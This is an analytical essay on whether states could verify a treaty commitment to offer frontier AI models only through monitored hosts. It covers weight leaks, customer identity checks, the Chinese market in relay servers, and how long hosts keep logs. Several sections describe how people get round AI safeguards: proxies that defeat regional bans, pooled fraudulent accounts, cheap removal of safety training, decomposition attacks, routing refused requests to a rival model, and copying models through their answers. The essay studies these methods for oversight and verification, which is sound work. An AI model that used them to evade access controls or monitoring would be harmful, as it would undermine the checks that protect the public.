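# Hosted access to AI models as an arms control measure, and whether states could verify it

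## What hosted access is and the two controls it stands between

Hosted access is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) model over a network while the model stays on its host's servers. The host may be the company that developed the model or a cloud company that runs it. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, for example, a data centre computes the answer and sends only that back. Other programs can also send requests, through an application programming interface (API). Hosted access began largely as a way to sell AI, but it has also attracted people who worry about misuse, because a host can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and shut them out. Arms control consists of agreements between states to limit weapons or their uses. As an arms control measure, hosted access would mean that states promise one another to allow access to their most capable models only through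 such hosts.

### What the holder of a model's weights can do

A host keeps back the file containing the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a trained model to produce an answer, known as inference, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one. These figures are out of date, but they show why the file matters so much. Someone who obtains it avoids the cost of training, which is far larger than the cost of inference. They still need chips and the model's architecture, the plan of calculations into which the weights fit, though RAND thought an attacker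 might infer the architecture from the weights. They can then run the model without anyone monitoring what they do.

A model's weights are a more definite object to guard than the techniques behind it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, and few people need to read the whole file. The techniques are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026).

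A holder can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024), by two analysts at a US Army research centre, describes doing this with a small open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. The analysts collected more than 4,300 unclassified documents from an Army website, used a second open model to turn them into about 500,000 questions and answers, and added about 300,000 general examples. Training took 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or about 72 hours including data generation. The Army had reason to want a copy instead of an account with a commercial provider, because a model on its own machines can work on classified networks with less risk of leaking secrets.

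Chinese military researchers had done something similar. As Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), six researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's leading research academy, took a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had made public and fine-tuned it into a military assistant called ChatBIT. They used 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean", and she questioned what so little data could achieve. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

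Her doubt is fair, and it also applies to the American project. Both teams showed that conversion is cheap, but not that a model of that size was much use in a war. The models available for conversion have since improved a great deal, and some need hardly any converting. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of an older and smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, for under $200.

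### Weight controls and end-use bans

One response is weight controls, which are rules on who may hold, publish, export or receive a model's weights. Export law is one place to write these rules. They are attractive because an official can block a transfer before any harm occurs, without having to work out what the recipient intends.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall released weights, and anyone who has them can copy, alter and share them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) observe in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a poor decision in one country creates risks in all countries, indefinitely, and that authorities can no longer see who is using the model and how. This is worse for a treaty than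 for a company, because one careless signatory or one successful thief could undermine the agreement for every other party. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for much the same reason.

Some critics doubt that guarding weights achieves anything. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the debate has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected what militaries already use AI for, which is intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets. It adds that attackers can use a model's answers to extract its training data or train an imitation of it. It recommends removing personal data from training sets and considering a complete separation of military systems from commercial models. Imitation is as much a problem for hosted access as for weight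 controls, since the attacker needs only an account. How good the imitations are is an empirical question, and the answer has to be weighed against the certainty that a leaked copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original.

The other response is an end-use ban, which prohibits a purpose, such as weapons design, whatever model is used, and does not restrict the model file itself. Meta tried a private version in its licence, which prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, the company replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, but it had few means of enforcing the licence because the researchers had their own copy of the model. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, noted the same difficulty with the licence for Llama 3.

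A treaty would put governments behind the prohibition, but inspectors would still have to find violations, which can look just like civilian work. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026), which summarises the congressional investigation, describes four Chinese military purchasing notices from 2026. One asked for the Chinese models DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records. Another specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack". A third sought servers to run both models for a command system, and a fourth wanted four Chinese model families for software development on a network with no internet connection. The notices are requests to buy and don't prove that the models were used. Still, an inspector who found Qwen on a server in a military compound could not tell from that alone whether it was being used for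 medical work or to plan an operation.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even if states could inspect each other's known military systems, a government might run the forbidden work on nominally civilian computers. Ruling that out could mean checking civilian computing comprehensively. As a partial solution, the paper suggests that in many cases states may trust their own intelligence agencies to find the relevant facilities, so nobody would need to inspect the civilian ones. That seems plausible for a weapon that needs a test site or a factory, but much less so for cyber operations or intelligence analysis, which can run in an ordinary data centre.

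### Structured access and the GPT-3 interface

Hosted access came out of a narrower worry about disinformation and spam. In 2019 OpenAI was unsure whether its text generator GPT-2 was safe to publish, so it released versions in stages and, having seen no significant misuse, eventually published the full weights. For the more capable GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) announced that customers would instead reach the model through an API. It gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, the models were too large and costly for most customers to run, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas with a published model "access cannot be adjusted". The first two reasons are commercial, so a host that recommends hosting may have a commercial interest in doing so. OpenAI did impose controls, however. At first it admitted only approved customers, reviewed each application before it went live, asked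 who its end users would be, and promised to cut off harmful uses.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) turned this practice into a general argument. Shevlane defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, designed to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. He starts from the idea that a model is both information, stored in a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work when the right computer runs it. A developer can let people use the tool, within limits, without giving them the file.

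Shevlane argues that the information needed to run a model cannot be divided into a safe part to publish and a dangerous part to withhold. Users need a certain amount of information to run the model at all, and once they have it they can use the model for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. Its makers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute for the code online could run the model without restriction, while the rest got nothing out of it. Publishing information is also a poor means of control because the publisher cannot take it back and recipients can pass it on.

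Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model. Shevlane considered applying both to software on the user's own machine, with encrypted weights or models designed to break when altered, but judged that this would be difficult. He preferred to keep models in the cloud except where running them locally may be unavoidable, as in a self-driving car, which cannot depend on a network connection.

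He also addressed the objection that hosted access concentrates power in AI companies. He replied that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives them no say over what others do, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that hosts apply. This reply is somewhat weaker when applied to rival states, because a government that sets a host's rules may also be the host's most important military customer.

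Full release and no release are the two ends of a range. Refusing all access has costs of its own, because outside researchers cannot then study the model and its benefits go unused, as Shevlane notes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise makes a case against a plain choice between open and closed. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted the possibilities in between into five groups:

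- sampling, which means sending prompts and reading the answers;
- fine-tuning the model;
- inspecting its internals;
- modifying its internals;
- receiving background material such as training data or details of the architecture.

A host can grant these forms of access separately and give an auditor more access than it gives a customer. However, letting someone inspect the full weights effectively gives them the weights.

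Advocates claim three advantages for hosting. The most basic is that no copy of the model leaves the host. This is true of the model file, but *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes researchers who used American models' answers to train Chinese models.

Hosting also lets the host see how its models are used. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, and that this would have been impossible had the hackers run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence doesn't cover hackers it missed, but the reasoning holds. OpenAI also learned from watching customers that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, according to its review of its first two years of running the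 API.

Finally, a host can withdraw access. Shevlane connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it is too late to undo them. A host that discovers a danger can restrict what the model does or cut off a customer, although it cannot take back the answers it has already given.

### The six clauses of a hosting commitment

To become an arms control measure, these practices have to become a promise that one state makes to another. No treaty contains such a promise in the form used here. The hosting commitment is a construct for analysis, assembled from separate proposals, and it has six clauses:

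1. Weights stay on declared servers. The host keeps every copy on machines that inspectors have been told about.
2. The host identifies its customers, with know-your-customer checks like those that banks carry out.
3. The host logs use, recording which account sent what to which model and what came back.
4. The host screens requests and can refuse them.
5. The host monitors changes to the model, above all fine-tuning on a customer's data.
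6. Outsiders can audit the host's compliance with all of this.

Shevlane's chapter and OpenAI's early rules already cover much of what the commitment requires of a host in dealing with customers, including vetting them, monitoring use, enforcing usage rules and approving modifications. Bucknall and Trager studied what outsiders need to see. But this work was concerned with developers, users and researchers, not with a foreign government that suspects the host of lying. That concern comes from research on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is keeping the rules, usually by detecting violations. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a party actually used.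 Inspectors can start with the list of declared servers.

### One request, from login to answer

An engineer at an imaginary surveying company wants a program that counts vehicles in aerial photographs. The sequence is illustrative because hosts differ in their details.

The identification clause applies before the engineer types anything. The company opens an account, and the host checks that the company exists, who is behind it and perhaps what it plans to build. The host then issues a login or a digital key. When the engineer sends the request, the host's system matches the key to the account and checks that the account is within its quota. Quotas limit cost and slow down anyone collecting answers in bulk to train a rival model.

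The provider starts logging when the request arrives, recording the account, the time, the text and the model requested. A smaller model or a set of rules may then screen the text and pass it, refuse it or flag it for a person to review. Counting vehicles is an ordinary task in surveying and traffic planning, so this request most likely passes.

The system then sends the request to a particular version of the model. If the company has fine-tuned its own version, the clause on changes matters because safeguards the host tested on the original may no longer work in the fine-tuned one. The host should have a record of the fine-tuning data and of any tests it ran afterwards.

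The server that runs the model should appear in the list of declared servers. It splits the request into tokens and runs them through the model, which gives every possible next token a score. A sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the choice is. When *T* is close to zero, the server nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. If the choice involves any chance, the same request can produce two different answers even if the operator is honest, which complicates an auditor's later attempt to recompute an answer.

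The host may screen the finished answer as well. It adds the answer to the log and sends it to the engineer, who receives a few pages of code and no part of the weights. If someone later uses the account to ask about recognising camouflaged armour, the host can compare the new requests with the old ones and suspend the account. The host cannot see where the company runs the code, so the log entry is the same whether the vehicles are lorries in a quarry or tanks near a border.

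Months later, under the audit clause, an outside auditor might pick this entry from the log and check whether the customer was genuine, whether the screening had worked as promised, and whether the declared model had produced the answer on a declared server. The log would not include requests run on an undeclared copy of the model, so auditors would also need a way to look for servers the host had not declared.

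## Identity checks on customers and the resale of accounts

The surveying company in the example opened its account under its own name, and a hosting commitment depends on customers doing so. A host relies on what it believes about a customer when it suspends an account, searches a log or reserves a model for certain laboratories. If that belief is wrong, the host can do everything else correctly and still miss the person it is looking for. Such mistakes are common. In September 2026, researchers reported tens of thousands of servers that give users in China access to American models whose makers refuse to serve them.

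### What the host asks for and what it can see

Hosts check identity in stages, and many customers go through only the first. Someone opening an ordinary account gives an email address and a way to pay, and the host sees the network address from which they connect. These details are easy to collect but prove very little about who the customer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the American developer of the Claude models, describes a bird flu researcher in a country that the company does not serve. The researcher used an automatically generated username, connected through the United States, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

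A stricter check requires identity documents. Commercial verification services typically compare a photograph of the customer's passport or identity card with one of their face. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) reports that established services charge a one-time fee of less than $2 per user. Checking ten million customers would therefore cost less than $20 million, which a leading developer can afford.

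Anthropic reserves its stricter identity check for accounts that look suspicious. When its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, they can require the user to verify their identity, and the company bans accounts that fail. Most customers avoid the check, but so does any reseller the systems don't detect. A treaty that required hosts to identify every customer would therefore go well beyond what Anthropic describes.

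Companies are harder to check than people because a registered company can still conceal who is behind it. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, ran a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. With such a company, a host would have to find out who owns and controls it, not just confirm that it is registered. Banks have to do the same and often find it difficult.

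Regional bans are a cruder filter. The host publishes a list of countries it serves and refuses connections, and sometimes payments, from anywhere else. In practice, it checks only where a connection appears to come from, so a customer can get around the ban by connecting through a server in a permitted country. Anthropic found customers doing this in most of its weapons and biology cases.

Sources disagree on who imposes these bans. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes them to the US government, while *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) attributes them to the companies. Anthropic says it bans users for violating its Supported Regions Policy, which fits the second version. The difference matters for enforcement because a company can change its policy at any time, and a customer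 who breaks a company's terms has not necessarily broken a law.

### Reserving stronger capabilities for vetted users

Knowing who a customer is can also help the host decide what to let them do. Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish between them, so its decision to answer or refuse is arbitrary. Refusing obstructs the researcher, while answering allows what Wybitul calls a decomposition attack, in which someone splits a plainly harmful request into a series of innocent-looking questions. The model can consider what users say about themselves, but they can make that up.

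Wybitul proposes that hosts get the missing context from outside the conversation. A host would work with experts to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and set the verification required for each. In his biology example, anyone can read basic material, instructions for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, a classifier identifies its category and the system looks up the user's credentials. A user who lacks the required credentials gets a refusal and a note of what to provide. In borderline cases, the host might allow the answer but log it more closely and review it before the user sees it.

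He argues that this can only benefit customers whose requests the host would otherwise refuse, because they gain the option of proving who they are. It would burden legitimate users if it applied to requests that hosts now answer, because they would have to verify themselves for something they used to get freely. He calculates that a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites an existing filtering system that wrongly refuses around 0.5%.

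The estimate is reassuring for a host but less so for biologists, who might ask most of the questions in that 0.85%. It also covers only one field. Programming accounts for a far larger share of the models' use, and a similar rule for security-related code would interrupt many more users. Wybitul presents the scheme as a concept and reports no trial of it.

Anthropic reached a similar position after investigating biological research on its own platform. In two of the cases, state-supported researchers redesigned toxins or catalogued venom components, work that could yield painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's biological filter let most of this work through, as intended. The company concluded that no classifier could permit the benefits and prevent the harm, and that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" was through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would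 need evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and the host would have to keep enough data to notice misuse.

Developers already restrict some models in this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to limit dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses where necessary, and to tighten access for users who often trigger its monitors. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview to the general public. Its Fable models are generally available, but their safeguards block many biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and hostile uses.

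Some evidence suggests that these restrictions change what people do. The bird flu researcher used only two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones reliably block that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help the researcher got was mostly clerical. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who wanted to learn from Fable's skill at hacking problems, gave up and turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. One host's restrictions may therefore send a determined customer to a competitor. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy the two Mythos models, which is encouraging, though the company can report only the attempts it noticed.

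*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that regulators, rather than hosts, decide how far to restrict access to each AI system. They would place each system in one of three tiers according to its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, choosing the highest tier that any of these indicated. People could use systems in the lowest tier anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use those in the highest. An international standards body would publish common criteria. If rival states adopted them, a customer refused by one host could not go to another with laxer rules.

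Vetting works less well when the customer's own government issues the credentials. A biosafety certificate shows that a laboratory is licensed to handle dangerous organisms, and a state weapons laboratory would have one too. Anthropic describes an application for research on making chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such scientists could pass a host's interview because they would be telling the truth as they knew it. Vetting is still useful for individuals who might act alone, but in a dispute between states the host would be relying on documents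 from the government under suspicion.

Wybitul acknowledges that his scheme would link people's names to their questions and might exclude researchers in countries without the right certificates. He does not discuss what happens when a verified customer sells access to someone else.

### The resale market

A relay, known in the trade as a transfer station, is a server that uses a pool of accounts at AI companies. Its operator gives each buyer a key that works on the relay. When a buyer sends a request, the relay passes it to the AI company through one of the pooled accounts and returns the answer, so the company sees only the relay.

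Resellers conduct much of this business openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. Feldman repeats this and adds that such sellers advertise on the software site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. He draws on The Information's reporting, so his account does not independently confirm it.

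Several kinds of business supply the relays. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports on an investigation by Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic. One popular relay program, which its developer publishes free on GitHub, listed 26 commercial sponsors:

- 15 sold access to AI models through relays;
- seven sold residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from household internet connections;
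- two sold accounts with AI services;
- one ran a delivery network built for relay traffic;
- one resold image and video generation.

The program handles user accounts and bills each customer separately, so an operator can go into business without writing software. Directory sites list the relays, according to the security company SOCRadar. Anthropic says that some operators save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers, and that the Chinese company SenseTime trained models on transcripts it had bought from such vendors.

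Relays often charge less than the AI companies do. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, attributes the discounts to how the resellers get their access, which includes abusing free trials and sometimes using stolen credit cards. Feldman reports that customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% also took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose issuers tie their value to an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets it suspected of Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis thinks the buyers may have wanted the new capabilities quickly, but says its data cannot confirm the cause.

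News coverage has given two figures for the number of relays, about 10,800 and more than 80,000. Both come from Team Cymru's investigation.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10,867 | Relays confirmed in an eight-day window of scanning data |
| 10,809 | Relays in that group running the popular program (9,456) or its predecessor (1,353) |
| More than 80,000 | The total that the count of confirmed relays later reached |
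| 304 | Relays in one cluster on rented servers in the United States |
| 17 | Relays that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's interface for programs |

The larger number is therefore a later count of the same thing. Markovic gives no scanning period for it, so some of the increase may come from longer searching rather than market growth. Neither figure counts customers or accounts. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the cluster of 304 relays, an average of about 13 per relay if each address used only one. That would fit a relay in Anthropic's report that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. But some relays may belong to a single company or a small group of friends, and others may serve thousands of people, so multiplying 13 by 80,000 would give a meaningless total.

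People were using the relays heavily. Over eight days in late August, the addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to the cluster and downloaded more than seven. The 17 relays that connected directly to Anthropic sent it 58 times as much data as they received. Team Cymru thought this could be a sign of large-scale automated querying, including the copying of a model through its answers, but it could not read the messages. Coding assistants might produce a similar imbalance, because they often send long files and the whole preceding conversation to get a short reply.

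Willison found that buyers wanted cheap access, a way around regional bans and, in some cases, data for training their own models. SOCRadar lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the buyers. Most of these people would not interest an arms control inspector, but a military laboratory using the same relay would be hard to distinguish from them.

### Moonshot, DeepSeek and the forwarded prompts

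People who buy from a relay know they are buying an American model, but Anthropic alleged in its September 2026 report that two Chinese companies had sent it requests from people who didn't know their requests were going to one. According to the report, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 forwarded requests over one ten-day period, most of them to its Opus models. They came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary customer.

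Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar but more selective. It says DeepSeek tagged customers who reached DeepSeek's models through certain coding tools, including some of Anthropic's own, and forwarded the requests of some of those customers to Claude. Anthropic attributes 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, but does not say how many were live customer requests. It says the companies in both cases also used the exchanges to train their own models. A third company, the phone maker Xiaomi, allegedly fed saved customer conversations to Claude for training, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi passed Claude's answers to its customers.

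Some of the forwarded material was sensitive. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thought probably had links to the People's Liberation Army, uploaded records of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords from several firms. A DeepSeek user sent working credentials for a Russian government database while handling data for an agency associated with the defence ministry. Other DeepSeek requests came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police.

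The Taiwanese article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside working hours. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that accusations about copying American models had no basis in fact or law. But the ministry was answering the US government, and had done so by 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman also asked Washington on 9 September to stop making false accusations. Neither statement is a denial that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' prompts.

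China's internet regulator then opened an investigation. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported this, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western reporting, adds that officials visited both companies and questioned executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was. The officials were concerned that military, police and corporate data had reached an American company in breach of Chinese data rules. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the inquiry does not focus on Alibaba, which Anthropic accused of the largest copying campaign. This suggests the regulator cares more about Chinese data leaving the country than about American models being copied.

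The main evidence for the allegation is Anthropic's own account. Anthropic competes with both firms, and its report gives totals and descriptions of the traffic but not the underlying records. It also says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests would go to a third party. But the claims are specific, and the accused companies' own regulator opened an inquiry, which means Beijing thought the claims worth checking. All the accounts of that inquiry seem to rely on The Information's unnamed sources, and none reports a finding.

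### Genuine records with the wrong name

If Anthropic is right, its log accurately recorded a request from a probable Chinese military user and the answer he received, but under the name of a customer who seemed to be in Singapore or Japan. An auditor could have checked that the account existed, that the request had been screened and that the declared model had answered, and found nothing wrong. The user could not have corrected the record either, because he thought he was using Kimi.

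Stolen keys create the same problem, even if the host has vetted its customer perfectly. Anthropic reports that criminals, whom it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters, stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the host's records would have pointed to a legitimate business.

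A single account can also carry requests from several sources. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in these pools had passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. The company concluded that different organisations often use the same relay networks. Even if an investigator identifies one user of an account, the next request may therefore come from someone else.

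The host can sometimes work out who is really using an account. Anthropic inferred the military connection in the Chengdu case from what the user had uploaded. In another case, a reseller's customer had used an account to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic linked that account to an operation it had already banned, because both used the same proxy servers. But making these connections takes investigation, and it depends on the host having kept the conversations. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers sent much of its traffic through a service that promises to retain no data, so there was less to examine.

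Resold accounts make a treaty harder to verify. Suppose a state accuses a rival's host of serving a prohibited military customer, and the host produces a log in which no such customer appears. The host may have obeyed the rules and been deceived, or it may have done only the checks it had to because the reseller paid its bills. A government that wanted to hide its own forces' use of a domestic model could even have a willing contractor open the account. The log would look much the same in each case, so an inspector would need other evidence to tell them apart.

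### What could be done about resellers

One remedy is to make resellers identify their own customers. Banks face a similar problem when one bank moves money for another's customers, and regulators expect the first to examine how well the second checks its clients. A similar rule for AI would cover cloud companies, services that route requests among many models, and other authorised intermediaries. It would have helped in the chikungunya case, where Anthropic banned the platform's accounts but researchers continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data. To protect privacy, a reseller could give the host a stable code for each customer and reveal the name only when an investigation required it.

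Illicit relays would ignore a rule requiring all resellers to register, since concealing the customer is part of what they sell. The rule might still make them easier to act against, because a host that found a dozen strangers sharing an unregistered account could close it without having to prove that any of them was dangerous.

Payment tracing could identify customers whom the host never sees, but its reach is limited. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in recommending it, and its own survey implies that 60% of the services took no cryptocurrency. Chinese companies hold the records of payments through WeChat and Alipay, and American investigators would struggle to obtain them without Beijing's help. The host's payment records show only how the reseller paid for its accounts, and if the reseller used a stolen card, they lead to the card's owner.

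Feldman and his co-authors argue that Washington already has the tools to act against resellers. An operator who runs a relay on stolen cards or keys has committed fraud, and prosecutors need no special law on AI to charge it, but they cannot reach a seller in Haidian. Sanctions can work from a distance by cutting a business off from American banks, suppliers and customers. They would worry a large developer that owned a relay through a shell company, or a proxy seller with clients around the world, more than an anonymous operator who could reopen under another name.

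The market offers few obvious targets. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no hosting provider had more than about 11% of them. Nearly all of those relays ran one of two programs by the same developer, but other people had copied the newer program's code more than 8,000 times on GitHub, so removing the original would achieve little. Similar programs also have honest uses. Willison describes two other relay programs as legitimate products that spread a heavy workload over several accounts. Account sellers and proxy sellers may be better targets, because relays need a supply of accounts and some of these suppliers advertise under their own brands.

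Hosts can also share what they know. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, and Anthropic says it passes findings to other developers and to governments. Sharing is especially useful because resellers use several hosts at once. The developer of the chikungunya researchers' platform built a mechanism that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. If Anthropic alone refused more requests, the mechanism could send those to the competitor too, and the research could continue.

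Even coordinated action has tended to work only briefly. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks behind it, but the operator regained access within days. Lists of blocked addresses go out of date as relays move, and they also block innocent people. An address on a rented server may pass to a new tenant, while a residential proxy uses the internet connection of a household that may know nothing about it. If hosts shared a blacklist, someone wrongly listed could lose access to every major model at once and would need a way to appeal.

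Checking every user's identity would also create a record linking named people to their medical worries, unfinished research and political questions, which both governments and thieves would want. Stricter regional enforcement would mainly affect people doing nothing dangerous. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

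A treaty could reduce the demand for relays by allowing hosts to serve identified civilians in the rival state. Students and programmers who buy from relays only because hosts don't serve their country could then open accounts in their own names. Some buyers would still use relays to get a discount or hide what they are doing, but investigators would have fewer relay customers to examine. American companies would have to be willing to sell to China, and Beijing would have to accept that its citizens' data would go to American servers. Beijing's investigation of Moonshot and DeepSeek suggests it would be reluctant to accept this.

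The same concern gives China its own reason to act against relays, which carry Chinese data to American companies without official control. Chinese authorities can enter the offices in Haidian, demand the payment records and close the shops on Taobao, which American prosecutors cannot do. If a clause obliged each state to police resellers on its own territory, the United States could check some of the results from outside by scanning for relays, as Team Cymru did.

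## Logging and screening what customers do

On their standard terms, the main American hosts keep most business customers' conversations for about a month, and some customers can arrange for the host to keep none. If the surveying company whose engineer wanted to count vehicles came under suspicion three months later, an auditor would want to read the exchange, but the record would probably be gone. The host therefore has to notice misuse while the record still exists, and it relies mostly on software to pick out the few requests that a person should read.

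### What hosts record and how long they keep it

Hosts record data about each customer's use as well as the conversation. OpenAI separates customer content, meaning prompts and responses, from system data such as account details, billing and usage statistics. Its abuse monitoring logs can contain both the content and the results of its screening software. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed four hosts' documentation in May 2026 and found that all four metered the tokens in each request and could trace requests to an account. A host can therefore often tell who paid for a request and how long the answer was, even after deleting the text. It can use these records to spot a sudden increase in an account's use, but not to find out whether the customer was designing a missile.

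How long the text survives depends on the model and the contract as well as the host. OpenAI's terms, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* set these periods for business customers:

| Service | What the host keeps | How long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
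| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | Customers whom OpenAI approves for reduced or zero retention |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days; up to two years if flagged | Customers with a zero-retention agreement |
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days | Some eligible customers of Fable, temporarily |
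| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, once a classifier finds suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's own environment | Up to 30 days | Master Agreement customers avoid human review, but not logging |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's flagship models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves, where it offers this |

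Google keeps logs for its ordinary models for 90 days, but it starts logging only after the classifier has found something. If the classifier misses a weapons project, there is no log to read later. Large organisations are the most likely to have a master agreement, so Google may log the best-resourced customers least.

Anthropic's terms have a similar effect. The company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, and it normally deletes other conversations within a month. The classifier therefore also determines which conversations are archived. If it fails to flag a project for a month, Anthropic normally begins deleting the project's earliest conversations.

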